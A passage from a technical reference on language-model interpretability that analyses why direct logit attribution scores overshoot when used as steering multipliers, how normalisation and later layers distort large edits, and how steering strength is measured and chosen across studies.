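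The "gate" features, which promote the answer "No", show why a single slope would not be enough. The most important one is most active when there is no injection, and its activation falls whether the experimenter adds the vector or subtracts it. Its slope at a coefficient of zero therefore gives little information about how far it will fall, but the integrated scores did identify it.

The researchers had first found the gates with DLA, by taking the 200 features with the most negative scores on the logit difference between "Yes" and "No". Resetting these features to the values they take without an injection cut the detection rate from 39.5% to 10.1%. Ablating the 200 features with the most positive DLA scores had no meaningful effect.

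### From a slope to a strength

Integration attributes an effect more accurately, but it requires a final strength to integrate up to. The main experiments in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* used a coefficient of 4, which the researchers found by trying several strengths and layers. Defining a score as the effect of a stated edit also requires choosing the edit's size first.

A component's slope can suggest how large an intervention to make. If the component has slope $g$ and the aim is to raise the logit difference by $D$, the first-order estimate of the right multiplier is $1 + D/g$. To gain 3 logits, a component with a slope of 6 needs a multiplier of 1.5, and a component with a slope of 0.5 needs a multiplier of 7. The required change gets smaller as the score gets larger, so using the scores themselves as strengths makes the largest changes to the components that need the smallest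 ones.

If several components share the work, the slopes $g_i$ give only one equation,

$$D = \beta \sum_i a_i g_i ,$$

and many combinations of multipliers satisfy it. Choosing among them requires some further aim, such as editing few components or leaving the rest of the output unchanged. Stoehr and colleagues built both of these aims into their training objective, and a gradient of the logit difference contains neither.

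The intervention size calculated from the slope may also be far outside the range where the slope holds. Suppose we want to raise the toy model's logit difference from 4 to 5 by scaling head A. A slope of 2 gives a multiplier of 1.5, but this raises the difference to only 4.54. No larger multiplier will reach 5, because the logit difference levels off just below 4.9 as head A comes to dominate the stream.

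## Why the scores are too large as multipliers, and whether one constant corrects them

The DLA scores that failed to steer the model on the Poland prompt were far larger than the learned multipliers. Stoehr and colleagues don't work out how large the difference should be, but the definition of DLA allows an estimate. The derivation and worked examples below are original to this reference.

### Overshoot by the sum of squares

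Assume frozen normalisation, and assume that an edit reaches the output only by its direct path. Multiplying a component's output by $1 + \beta a_i$ then multiplies its term in the DLA sum by the same number, so the logit difference becomes

$$Y(\beta) = Y(0) + \beta \sum_i a_i d_i .$$

Using the scores as the strengths means setting $a_i = d_i$, which gives

$$Y(\beta) = Y(0) + \beta \sum_i d_i^2 .$$

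Positive and negative scores partly cancel in the original total, but their squares can't cancel because none of them is negative. A positive $\beta$ strengthens every component that favours the correct answer and weakens or reverses every component that opposes it, so all the changes favour the correct answer.

Suppose four components have scores of 4, 2, −3 and −1. The scores add up to 2, so the model prefers the correct answer by 2 logits, but their squares add up to 30. The table compares the effect of $\beta = -1$ with that of a much milder edit, derived in the next part.

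| Score | Multiplier at $\beta = -1$ | New contribution | Milder multiplier | New contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −3 | −12 | 0.6 | 2.4 |
| 2 | −1 | −2 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| −3 | 4 | −12 | 1.3 | −3.9 |
| −1 | 2 | −2 | 1.1 | −1.1 |
| Total: 2 | | −28 | | −1 |

The answer flips when the total falls below zero, which happens for any $\beta$ below $-2/30$, or about −0.067. At that threshold, the multipliers are 0.73, 0.87, 1.2 and 1.07. A strength of −1 is about 15 times the threshold, and so about 15 times as large as necessary.

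The added logits grow with the square of the score, so larger scores make the problem much worse. In *Semantic Gravity Wells*, the 12.4 logits that favoured the forbidden word came from the MLP of a single layer. At $\beta = 1$, that layer's multiplier would be 13.4, which would add another 154 logits to the word. A score of 25, at the end of the colour scale for the Poland prompt, would add 625.

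Scores well below one logit are too small as multipliers. If two components have scores of 0.3 and 0.2, the total is 0.5 but the squares add to only 0.13, so $\beta = -1$ doesn't flip the answer. Whether DLA scores are too large or too small as multipliers therefore depends on the unit.

Doubling the length of the unembedding vectors doubles the four scores in the table to 8, 4, −6 and −2 and their total to 4, but quadruples the sum of squares from 30 to 120. The answer now flips at a $\beta$ of about −0.033, half the previous value. The multipliers at that point are still 0.73, 0.87, 1.2 and 1.07, so the edit that flips the answer is the same. The conversion from scores to multipliers changes because $\beta$ has units of 1/logit.

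The right coefficient for a steering vector similarly depends on the length of the activations it is added to. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026), which steers models away from sycophancy, tries coefficients of up to 5,000 on a Gemma model but up to 500 on a Qwen model, whose activations are shorter at the edited layer. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) accounts for this by expressing the strength as a fraction of the current activation's length. A strength of 0.2 then adds a vector one fifth as long as the activation, in any layer of any model.

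### The smallest multipliers that give a chosen change

Many sets of multipliers could change the logit difference by the same amount $\Delta$. One way to choose among them is to keep the multipliers as close to 1 as possible, by minimising $\sum_i a_i^2$ with $\beta$ fixed at 1. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

$$\Delta^2 = \Big(\sum_i a_i d_i\Big)^2 \le \sum_i a_i^2 \, \sum_i d_i^2 ,$$

and the two sides are equal only if the $a_i$ are proportional to the scores. The smallest multipliers therefore have

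$$a_i = \frac{\Delta \, d_i}{\sum_j d_j^2} .$$

For $\Delta = -3$ in the four-component example, this formula divides the scores by −10 and gives the milder multipliers in the table. The squares of the $a_i$ add up to 0.3, whereas producing the same $\Delta$ with the first component alone would take a multiplier of 0.25 and a squared edit of 0.56.

When several components together produce the intended effect, the total edit is smallest if the components with the most effect per unit of multiplier change the most. The earlier rule that a component with a larger slope needs a smaller change applies when one component produces the whole effect.

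On these assumptions, the DLA scores are wrong only in scale, and one constant per prompt corrects them. Flipping an answer requires multiplying the scores by $-Y/\sum_j d_j^2$. This factor can be computed from the scores, so it needs no training. It varies between prompts because it depends on how far the model's current answer is ahead of the alternative and how much the scores cancel.

The best pattern also depends on what counts as a small edit. DLA scores are the best pattern under one reasonable definition, but other definitions are just as reasonable. Stoehr and colleagues penalise the sum of the absolute values $|a_i|$, which in the linear model would put the whole edit on the component with the largest score. An experimenter might instead minimise the squared lengths of the added vectors, $\sum_i a_i^2 \lVert c_i \rVert^2$. The best $a_i$ would then be proportional to $d_i / \lVert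 c_i \rVert^2$, so a component that scores high only because its output is long would get a smaller multiplier than one proportional to its score.

### Patching scores in the same unit

The unit of the scores can't be the whole explanation, because activation patching can also produce scores in logits, and its scores did steer the model.

Stoehr and colleagues may have normalised the patching scores, though they don't mention doing so. *A Implies B* (2024), a study of logical reasoning, rescales its logit differences so that a head's patching score stays roughly between 0 and 1. If Stoehr and colleagues used raw logits, patching succeeded because its scores happened to be small. With unembedding vectors a hundred times as long, the same model's patching scores would reach about 20 instead of 0.2 and produce multipliers as extreme as those from DLA.

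There is a simple reason to expect patching scores to be smaller. A patch at the last position replaces $c_i$ with $c_i'$. Its direct effect under frozen normalisation is

$$\frac{w \cdot (c_i' - \mu(c_i'))}{\sigma(r)} - d_i ,$$

so anything the component contributes on both prompts cancels. Suppose an MLP layer favours "London" over "Warsaw" by 25 logits after every prompt of this form, perhaps because London is the more common word. Its DLA score has a size of 25, but patching in its output from a similar prompt has no direct effect at all. The formula is exact on the stated assumptions. That shared contributions caused the large scores on the Poland prompt is only a conjecture, but researchers could test it by subtracting each component's average score over similar prompts.

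### Why an overshoot should still flip the answer

The size of the scores doesn't explain the failure either, at least in the linear model, because the effectiveness measure of Stoehr and colleagues doesn't penalize a logit difference that is too large. In the four-component example, the logit difference is 32 at $\beta = 1$ and −28 at $\beta = -1$, which would count as perfect. The same holds whenever the sum of the squared scores exceeds the absolute value of the original logit difference.

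If the derivation's assumptions had held, using DLA scores of the reported size as multipliers would have flipped the answer by a wide margin. The failure to flip it is therefore evidence that something outside the derivation went wrong. Large multipliers could still be the cause, but only through their effect on parts of the model that the derivation leaves out.

### What the final normalisation does to a large edit

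The assumption of frozen normalisation is inaccurate even for ordinary edits. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) compared DLA scores for the heads of GPT-2 Small with the effect of subtracting each head's output from the final stream and recomputing the scale. Across 1,000 text sequences, the average error was 49% of the average effect. They also fine-tuned GPT-2 models to work with a fixed scale in place of layer normalisation, which made their predictions slightly worse. In the fine-tuned GPT-2 Small the error was zero, so the final normalisation caused all of the error in the original model.

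Wendler omits layer normalisation on the grounds that a first-order approximation represents it well. This doesn't conflict with the 49% error, because a first-order approximation includes the initial change in the divisor, which frozen normalisation leaves out. For head A in the earlier toy model, the first-order slope is 2 and the DLA score is 6.

The toy model also shows what happens to a large edit. Its components have DLA scores of −1, 6, −3 and 2, which sum to 4 and whose squares sum to 50. The following table gives $1 + \beta a_i$ for these scores.

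| $\beta$ | Logit difference, scale frozen | Logit difference, scale recomputed |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | −46 | −5.4 |
| −0.2 | −6 | −4.5 |
| −0.08 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.2 | 14 | 5.3 |
| 1 | 54 | 5.4 |

Recomputing the scale removes most of the overshoot. A normalised vector has a fixed length, so its dot product with the answer direction has an upper limit, about 5.7 here. But the answer flips at the same $\beta$ in both columns. The final normalisation divides the logit difference by a positive number, and that can't change its sign. (Real models have constant terms that the toy model lacks, and these would move the flip slightly.)

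The same holds for edits of any size. As $\beta$ grows, the stream comes to consist almost entirely of the added vector $\sum_i d_i c_i$, and the logit difference approaches

$$\pm \frac{\sigma(r) \sum_i d_i^2}{\sigma\big(\sum_i d_i c_i\big)} ,$$

with the sign of $\beta$. So if later components don't react, normalisation limits how far the logit difference can move but doesn't stop the scores from flipping the answer.

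Predictions for other tokens may get worse, however, because the remaining components make up a smaller share of the normalised stream. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) prove in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* that as the coefficient on a steering vector added at every position grows, the logits approach those of the normalised steering vector alone, so in the limit the prompt no longer affects the output. This result doesn't carry over fully to scaling, because the vectors that scaling enlarges still depend on the prompt. But the enlarged components can still outweigh the rest of the model's contribution, including information about which words fit the sentence.

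Normalisation also complicates the claim that the pattern of the scores is right. With the scale recomputed, the initial slopes of the four toy components are −2, 2, −2 and 2. The best edit for a very small change in the logit difference therefore changes all four multipliers by the same amount, although the DLA scores differ by up to a factor of six. The DLA pattern is still the best for an edit that just flips the answer, because only the sign of the logit difference matters and the divisor doesn't affect it. *AtP* similarly found that freezing the normalisation mostly makes patching estimates less accurate when the patched vector is close to the original, and more accurate when the two point in very different directions.

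### Reversed outputs and unusual inputs to later layers

With unscaled DLA scores, many multipliers are negative. At $\beta = 1$, every component with a score below −1 has a negative multiplier, and at $\beta = -1$, every component with a score above 1 does. A negative multiplier reverses the component's output, which is an unnatural edit but doesn't by itself prevent steering. Yu and colleagues successfully steered Pythia-1.4B with a multiplier of −0.7 on its memory head. If the scores were used as strengths, a head with a score of −10, the lowest in their sample, would get that multiplier at $\beta = 0.17$ and a multiplier of −9 at $\beta = 1$.

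Yu and colleagues reversed a single head, whereas the DLA edit on the Poland prompt changed the attention and MLP outputs of every layer. Suppose an MLP layer's output is a fifth as long as the rest of the stream. A multiplier of 26 makes it more than five times as long as the rest. The next layer normalises its input, so it receives mostly this one vector. Later layers were not trained on such inputs and could respond in ways that have nothing to do with the answer direction. The change in length follows from arithmetic, but it is a conjecture that the later layers' response caused the failure.

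Baroni and colleagues also tested attribution patching on the models without layer normalisation, using 480 prompts about indirect objects. Removing normalisation made DLA exact but did not make attribution patching more accurate. They conclude that the errors in attribution patching probably come from other non-linear parts of the transformer. Because attribution patching estimates total effects, this suggests that the response of later layers would remain a problem even if normalisation weren't one.

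*Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026) found signs of a breakdown at large strengths. It steers several values at once and corrects for overlaps between their steering vectors. On Llama-3.1-8B, a strength of 15 was too weak to have a measurable effect, and at 30 the plain version of the correction got worse. The paper suggests non-linear effects had become dominant. But on a 3-billion-parameter model with different vectors, the correction still worked at 45, so there doesn't seem to be a universal threshold.

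The patching scores kept the inputs to later layers fairly normal only because the scores were small. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that patching tends to keep a model closer to its normal inputs than ablation does, because the patched activations come from a real run. But this applies to how researchers measure the scores, so it can't explain why the patching scores steered better in a test that used all the scores in the same way, as multipliers.

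### Scores at positions without a direct path

Scores at earlier token positions pose a different problem. The Poland prompt has about 18 tokens, and Stoehr and colleagues scored two outputs per layer at each of them. With 12 layers, that gives about 430 multipliers, of which only 24 are at the last position. Under the derivation's assumptions, the other multipliers have no effect on the answer, whatever their size. In the real model, they affect the answer only through later attention heads, in directions that the scores don't predict.

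Dividing all the scores by one constant would shrink these edits but leave their pattern as it was. Let $g_i$ be the real slope of the logit difference with respect to multiplier $i$, including all later effects. For small $\beta$ the change in the logit difference is $\beta \sum_i a_i g_i$, and what matters is the cosine similarity between strengths and slopes:

$$\cos\theta = \frac{\sum_i a_i g_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i g_i^2}} .$$

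To first order, an edit that follows the DLA scores must be $1/\cos\theta$ times as large as the best possible edit, where $\theta$ is the angle between the scores and the slopes. In the toy model the cosine is 0.85, so the edit must be only 18% larger. With a cosine of 0.1, it must be ten times as large, which may damage the output before the answer flips. With a negative cosine, small edits push the answer the wrong way.

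The many scores at earlier positions could make the cosine low, but so could later layers at the last position. Apart from the normalisation scale, which a single constant can correct, *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* lists two sources of error in scores for the direct path. Later attention heads may amplify one head's contribution and cancel or even reverse another's, which a single constant can't correct. The direct score also entirely misses the contribution of a head whose output favours the answer only after a later MLP layer has transformed it, and multiplying by a constant can't restore that contribution.

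Baroni and colleagues also report that in GPT-2 Medium, the activation vectors at the first token are nearly ten times as long as those elsewhere. A DLA score at the first token could therefore be about ten times too large if an analyst skipped the division by the scale or used the scale from another position. More than half the heads in the original model give the first token at least 30% of their attention on average, so an extreme multiplier there could disturb many heads. Stoehr and colleagues don't give enough detail to show whether either problem occurred on the Poland prompt.

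### A procedure for rescaling the scores

Anyone who wants to use DLA scores as strengths can avoid the known problems at little cost. The scores should come from the last position only, with one common scale $\sigma(r)$, and the edits should stay at that position too. Dividing each score by the sum of squares gives

$$a_i = \frac{d_i}{\sum_j d_j^2} .$$

With these strengths, $\beta$ is the change in the logit difference, in logits, that the linear model predicts. Setting $\beta = -3$ in the four-component example gives the multipliers 0.6, 0.8, 1.3 and 1.1.

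The next step is to increase the magnitude of $\beta$ from a small value, such as a tenth of a logit, in both the positive and negative directions, and measure the actual logit difference each time. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) fits a straight line to the logit differences at several strengths and uses its slope to measure steerability. With the rescaled scores, the slope near zero should be 1 if the assumptions hold. A slope of 0.3 on every prompt would mean the scores need one further constant, while slopes that change sign from prompt to prompt would mean no fixed constant works.

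Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest a two-step search for the final strength of a steering vector, and the method suits multipliers equally well. The experimenter first finds the largest strength before the output clearly degenerates, for example by collapsing onto a few tokens. Within that range, the experimenter then picks the strength with the greatest effect that keeps the loss of quality within a fixed limit.

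Side effects have to be measured separately, because a logit difference covers only two tokens. One possible measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the edited and unedited predictions, which *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) uses to rule out edits too disruptive for any intended answer to survive. For most of the edits it tested, the divergence rose almost linearly at strengths between 5 and 20. But the fitted lines give a divergence of around 7 to 10 when extended back to zero strength, whereas an unedited model would have a divergence of zero. Much of the disruption must therefore arise below a strength of 5 or have causes other than strength, which is a good reason to start a sweep at low strengths.

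The experimenter should also choose $\beta$ on prompts that are not used in the final test. *Playing Devil's Advocate* splits its questions in half for this purpose and compares each steering vector with ten random vectors at the same coefficient. For multipliers, a suitable control is to shuffle the DLA scores among the components, which keeps the sizes of the scores but randomizes which component gets which score.

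### An experiment that would settle the question

Nobody seems to have tested whether rescaled DLA scores can steer a model. A direct test would repeat the comparison by Stoehr and colleagues on several hundred prompts in more than one model, with five sets of strengths at the last position: DLA scores, patching scores, real slopes from a backward pass, learned scalars and shuffled DLA scores. Researchers would rescale each set to the same sum of squares and increase $\beta$ over several orders of magnitude until the answer flips. They would then compare the sets by the size of the edit and the Kullback–Leibler divergence at the flip.

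If one constant is enough, the DLA scores should flip the answer with edits about as small and harmless as those from the slopes or the learned scalars, and much smaller than those from the shuffled scores. If the edits have to be much larger, or the answer never flips, the pattern of the scores is wrong as well as their scale. Applying one value of $\beta$, chosen on separate prompts, to the original scores would test the stronger claim that a single constant works for a whole task.

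Two variations would help find the cause of a failure. Adding back the scores at earlier positions would show how much they contributed to the original result. Running the test on the GPT-2 models without layer normalisation would remove the error from the frozen scale, so any remaining failure at the last position would have to come from how later layers respond.

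## How strong steering has to be and how outputs respond to strength

Even correctly rescaled DLA scores have to be multiplied by some chosen $\beta$. Experiments with steering vectors show roughly how large an edit must be to change a model's answers, and how much larger it can get before the text becomes incoherent. But researchers report strengths in different units, so their numbers have to be converted first.

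### One edit in several units

A multiplier of $1 + \beta a_i$ sets the size of an edit relative to the component's own output. Experimenters who steer with a raw difference vector (the average activation on one set of prompts minus the average on another) report strength as its coefficient. A coefficient of 1 shifts an activation by the distance between the two averages. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) tests coefficients from −1.5 to 1.5. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* sets strength as a fraction of the activation's norm (its length) and tests values from 0 to 1. For sparse-autoencoder features, some researchers use multiples of the feature's largest activation on a big collection of texts.

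In *The Eiffel Tower Llama*, Louapre (2025) adds a vector of length 8.5 to the residual stream at layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Activations at that layer have a norm of roughly 15, and the feature's largest recorded activation is 4.77. The table gives the strength of this edit in each unit, assuming a raw difference vector of length 4 and a component output of length 5, both pointing in the feature's direction.

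| Unit | Length of one unit | Strength of the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Vector of length one | 1 | 8.5 |
| Raw difference vector | 4 | 2.1 |
| Feature's maximum activation | 4.77 | 1.8 |
| Component's own output | 5 | 1.7 (a multiplier of 2.7) |
| Typical activation norm | 15 | 0.57 |

Steering strengths are easiest to compare between layers as fractions of the activation norm. Louapre found that the norm in this model grows roughly in proportion to the layer number, so a vector of length 8.5 would be longer than the activation at layer 7 but about a third as long as the activation at layer 27.

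Coefficients from different studies can't be compared without knowing which layers were steered and how long the vectors were. *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) got coherent text only up to a coefficient of 0.4. This is a twentieth of Louapre's coefficient, but the edits aren't necessarily twenty times milder, because the method adds a vector at every layer and the size of each edit also depends on the vector's length. A long difference vector doesn't guarantee a strong effect either. Across 50 behaviours, *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found no meaningful relationship between how far apart the two sets of activations were and how well steering worked.

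### The usable range for an Eiffel Tower feature

Louapre wanted to reproduce Golden Gate Claude, a 2024 demonstration in which Anthropic steered a model into constantly mentioning the Golden Gate Bridge. He chose a feature that is active on mentions of the Eiffel Tower and generated answers to the same 50 prompts at different steering coefficients. A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 2 on each of three criteria: reference to the tower, instruction following and fluency.

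Below a coefficient of 5, the model's answers barely changed. Between 5 and 10, references to the tower increased while the other two scores dropped abruptly, with a threshold at around 7 to 9. At higher values, the model produced strings such as "E E E E E", and references to the tower became rarer again. The best coefficient was 8.5, judged by the harmonic mean of the three scores, which is zero if any score is zero.

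Even a coefficient of 8.5 was a poor compromise. The harmonic mean averaged 0.44 on 400 further prompts, compared with 1.67 for an unsteered model whose system prompt told it to mention the tower. The right strength also depended on the prompt. When the prompt was "Who are you?", the model claimed to be a large metal structure at a coefficient of 8 and produced gibberish at 11. When the prompt asked for business ideas, the output showed no obvious effect at 8 and clearly mentioned the tower at 11. No single coefficient works for both prompts, so a strength computed from scores averaged over prompts would have the same problem.

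Anthropic had reported using 5 to 10 times the maximum activation, which would be about 25 to 50 in the model Louapre steered, but he got gibberish almost every time above 20. He had more success with clamping, which fixes the feature's activation at a chosen value instead of adding to its existing value. Clamping increased references to the tower without lowering the other scores. Steering eight related features together brought little further benefit.

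Half the activation norm is only a rough guide, because this result comes from one concept in one model and the harmonic mean was noisy. It still gives a scale for judging the multipliers from the Poland prompt. In the earlier example of an MLP layer whose output is a fifth as long as the stream, the largest learned multiplier adds a vector 1% as long as the stream. The largest DLA multiplier adds a vector that is, relative to the stream, about nine times as long as Louapre's best edit.

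### A theory of the response

Taimeskhanov and colleagues derive how outputs should respond to steering strength in a simple model. A concept is a set of tokens, such as all lowercase letters, and each context contains tokens from only one concept. The model turns a context into a vector $h$ and multiplies it by a matrix $W$ to get the logits, with no later layers or normalisation. Its next-token probabilities exactly match those of its training data. The steering vector $v$ is the average $h$ over contexts with the target concept minus the average over contexts without it.

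Adding $\alpha v$ to $h$ adds $\alpha W v$ to the logits. Because the model's predictions are perfect, the entry of $Wv$ for token $z$ is, up to a constant shared by all tokens,

$$M(z) = \operatorname*{mean}_{\text{with concept}} \log p(z \mid c) \; - \operatorname*{mean}_{\text{without concept}} \log p(z \mid c) ,$$

and the steered probabilities are

$$p_\alpha(z) \propto p_0(z)\, e^{\alpha M(z)} .$$

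A token's probability rises only while its $M(z)$ is above the average of $M$ over all tokens, weighted by their current probabilities. That average increases with $\alpha$, so most tokens first gain probability and then lose it to tokens with a higher $M$, and only the tokens with the highest $M$ keep gaining.

Suppose an experimenter steers towards joy and the vocabulary has three tokens, "the", "happy" and "ecstatic", with $M$ equal to 0, 1 and 2.

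| $\alpha$ | "the" | "happy" | "ecstatic" | Both joy words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.0% | 9.0% | 1.0% | 10.0% |
| 1 | 73.9% | 20.1% | 6.1% | 26.1% |
| 2 | 42.6% | 31.5% | 25.9% | 57.4% |
| 3 | 13.3% | 26.8% | 59.8% | 86.7% |
| 5 | 0.4% | 5.7% | 93.9% | 99.6% |

The probability of "happy" peaks at a strength of about 2.25. The combined probability of the two joy words follows an S-shaped (sigmoid) curve, as the theory predicts for the target concept. But the logit difference between "ecstatic" and "the" is $-4.5 + 2\alpha$, which is linear in the strength $\alpha$. The curves in the table come entirely from converting logits to probabilities.

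For general quality, the theory uses cross-entropy, the average negative log-probability of the correct next token. Close to $\alpha = 0$, its increase is

$$\Delta \mathrm{CE} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\, \overline{\mathrm{Var}(M)}\; \alpha^2 ,$$

where the bar denotes an average over contexts. There is no term proportional to $\alpha$ because the unsteered model already predicts its training data as well as possible, so steering in either direction makes it worse. Halving a small strength therefore cuts the loss of quality to about a quarter but the shift in the logit difference only to a half.

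Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested these predictions on eleven models with up to 8 billion parameters and on twelve concepts, including joy, evil and lying. On a million tokens of web text, cross-entropy was U-shaped around zero strength and flattened at large strengths, where normalisation makes the output independent of the prompt. The probabilities of most individual tokens rose and then fell, as expected. The predicted S-shaped curve for the target concept appeared less reliably, and the researchers call that prediction "more often true than false". In some cases the output became mostly punctuation. In another case, references to evil seemed to rise early and then dip, because the judge model had counted words such as "cold" and "sad" as evil. A stricter instruction to the judge removed most of the early rise.

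In the theory, the target concept becomes ever more likely as steering strength increases, whereas Louapre saw references to the tower decline at high strengths. These results don't necessarily conflict, because Taimeskhanov and colleagues told their judge to accept any word linked to the concept, even in a meaningless sentence. At a coefficient of 200, their joy vector favoured words such as "happiness" and "laughter". These count as joy even when repeated, whereas repeating the letter "E" doesn't count as mentioning the Eiffel Tower.

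### Where real models leave the straight line

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, gave Llama-3.1-8B yes-or-no questions about whether it would say things typical of, for example, a narcissist. They modelled steering as a shift in the log-odds of the persona's answer, proportional to the steering vector's coefficient, with a separate shift for examples of the persona in the prompt. For steering strengths left out of the fit, the predicted probabilities had a correlation of 0.98 with Llama's actual probabilities.

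A steady shift in log-odds can look like a sudden change in behaviour. At log-odds of −4, the persona's answer has a probability of 2%. Raising the log-odds by 2 brings it to only 12%, but raising them by another 4 brings it to 88%. This may partly explain Louapre's threshold, since he scored finished answers rather than logits. The correlation of 0.98 is weaker evidence that the log-odds stay linear at the extremes, because a probability near 0 or 1 hardly changes even if they don't.

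*Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared the probabilities of two complete answers to the same question, one expressing a concept and one expressing its opposite, in Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B. The log-odds between the answers grew roughly linearly at small steering strengths, then the curve bent and levelled off. The curves had similar shapes for steering vectors and for two kinds of edit to the model's weights. The combined probability of the two answers, which Xu and colleagues use to measure whether the model can still do the task, was highest near zero strength and fell as steering grew stronger in either direction.

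Their explanation is that strong steering moves activations out of the region seen in training, so later layers can no longer process them properly. But normalisation would make the log-odds level off even if every later layer worked perfectly. The model's loss of the ability to do the task is better evidence for their explanation, though Taimeskhanov and colleagues' limiting result also predicts some of this.

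A slope measured at zero strength can also miss a change in what the feature does. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) tests each feature at a range of coefficients and looks for "mode switches", where a behaviour fades at some strength although the text stays coherent. A mode switch requires the behaviour to be at least 30 percentage points less frequent than at its peak, with fewer than 10% of outputs degenerating.

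Larger models also lose coherence. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) found that uniform steering of Qwen3.6-27B raised cross-entropy more at higher coefficients, consistent with the judge's lower coherence ratings. To compare methods whose coefficients are in different units, *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) runs a binary search between 0 and 10 for the coefficient that gives each method a target level of coherence, then compares how strongly the outputs express a trait. The search relies on coherence falling steadily as the coefficient rises.

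### Solving for the smallest strength

A linear probe can give a strength without a search. Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RAPTOR*, train a logistic regression on a layer's activations to estimate the probability that a concept is present. The probe computes $g(h) = w \cdot h + b$ and converts it to a probability with the sigmoid function. Adding $\alpha v$ in the direction $v = w / \lVert w \rVert$ raises $g$ by exactly $\alpha \lVert w \rVert$. The smallest strength that reaches a target probability $p_0$ is therefore

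$$\alpha = \max\left(0,\; \frac{\mathrm{logit}(p_0) - g(h)}{\lVert w \rVert}\right), \qquad \mathrm{logit}(p_0) = \log \frac{p_0}{1 - p_0} .$$

For a target of 0.9999, the logit is 9.21. If the current value of $g$ is 1.21 and $w$ has length 0.8, the strength is $(9.21 - 1.21) / 0.8 = 10$. If the activation already meets the target, the strength is zero. Gao and colleagues took this rule from an earlier method called GCAV, and their contribution is how they train the probe.

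They applied the rule separately at up to 26 layers for each prompt, with a target probability of 0.9999 for adding a concept and 0.0001 for removing it. The table covers only cases where the activation didn't already meet the target, and it lists strengths as coefficients of a unit vector.

| Dataset and direction | Share of cases edited | Median | 90th percentile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
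| True and false statements, towards truth | 56% | 6.88 | 59.25 | 81.5 |
| True and false statements, away from truth | 83% | 10.50 | 66.50 | 97.5 |
| Hate speech, towards | 65% | 6.80 | 49.00 | 67.5 |
| Hate speech, away | 54% | 4.70 | 24.50 | 249 |
| Sarcasm, towards | 72% | 8.83 | 28.00 | 143 |
| Sarcasm, away | 63% | 6.20 | 30.75 | 211 |
| Positive sentiment, towards | 79% | 12.38 | 29.25 | 130 |
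| Positive sentiment, away | 62% | 3.57 | 21.25 | 184 |

The medians are of the same order as Louapre's 8.5, but the maximum can be over fifty times the median. Most of the extreme values occur in late layers. Larger activation norms in those layers may explain part of this, but probably not all of it. For steering away from hate speech, the median strength rose sevenfold, from 35 at layer 13 to 249 at layer 26, whereas norms would only double between those layers if they grew in proportion to depth.

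The rule reached the probe's target in every case, but this follows from the equation and is little evidence of how the text changed. In one example from Gao and colleagues, steering towards hate speech produced the sentence "Understanding diverse perspectives fosters a richer and more inclusive society." In a separate test, a judge model rated continuations of neutral film prompts on a ten-point scale. On the 160 cases that were valid for every method, the strength of the target sentiment rose from 1.74 without steering to 2.88 with it, a modest change given that the probe's probability for the target was close to 1. The choice of target is also somewhat arbitrary. Starting from $g = 0$, a target of 0.9999 requires about four times the strength that a target of 0.9 does.

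This rule divides the desired change by a slope, as does the earlier rule that sets a multiplier of $1 + D/g$ from an attribution. The attribution's slope describes the model's output, but only near zero strength. This rule instead uses the probe's slope, which is constant at any strength but describes the probe's reading, and that reading may be only weakly related to the output.

### How far a slope can be trusted

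A score can set a strength only where the output responds almost linearly. If the final normalisation were the only source of nonlinearity, fairly large edits would meet this condition. Suppose the logit difference starts at zero and the added vector is at right angles to the final residual stream. If the vector is $f$ times as long as the stream, normalisation divides its effect by $\sqrt{1 + f^2}$. The linear estimate is then too high by 0.5% at $f = 0.1$, 12% at $f = 0.5$ and 41% at $f = 1$. Louapre's best strength was roughly $f = 0.5$, where this error would be tolerable.

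Later layers are likely to end the linear range at a lower strength. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) points out that the terms a first-order estimate leaves out grow with the square of the edit's length, so doubling the edit roughly quadruples the error. Guo and colleagues found that gradient attributions became noticeably less accurate at strengths that changed answers. Xu and colleagues place the linear region at small strengths. Louapre's scores hardly moved until the coefficient reached 5, then changed abruptly. These results don't support one limit for all models, but a slope seems safe to use for small shifts in log-odds and doubtful near the strengths that visibly change the text.

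*Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (2026) uses a separate linear approximation for each layer instead of one slope for the whole edit. It computes each layer's steering vector from the activation that arrives there, so a later edit can compensate for an error in an earlier one.

When DLA scores are used as strengths at the last position, an experimenter can at least check the size of the edit before running it, by comparing the length of $\beta \sum_i a_i c_i$ with that of the residual stream. In the earlier toy model with head A, the unscaled scores ($\beta = 1$) add a vector 9.2 times as long as the stream. The edit at $\beta = -0.08$, which is barely enough to flip the answer, adds a vector 0.74 times as long as the stream. In a real model, even the smaller edit would be large enough to require a direct test.

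## How far a direct effect differs from the total effect

A DLA score leaves out how later components respond to an edit, so the edit can miss its predicted effect even when it is small enough for the output to respond linearly. This omission isn't a mistake in DLA, because McGrath and colleagues use the score to measure only the direct effect. But an experimenter who scales a component in a running model gets the total effect.

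A single constant can correct for the difference between direct and total effects only if their ratio is about the same for every component.

### Erasure in a four-layer model

In 2021, Elhage and colleagues speculated that some components free up room in the residual stream by removing what earlier components wrote there. Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found a clear case in GELU-4L, a transformer with four layers and a 512-dimensional stream. The model is tiny by today's standards, but they could track every component's output through all of its layers. They used the projection ratio

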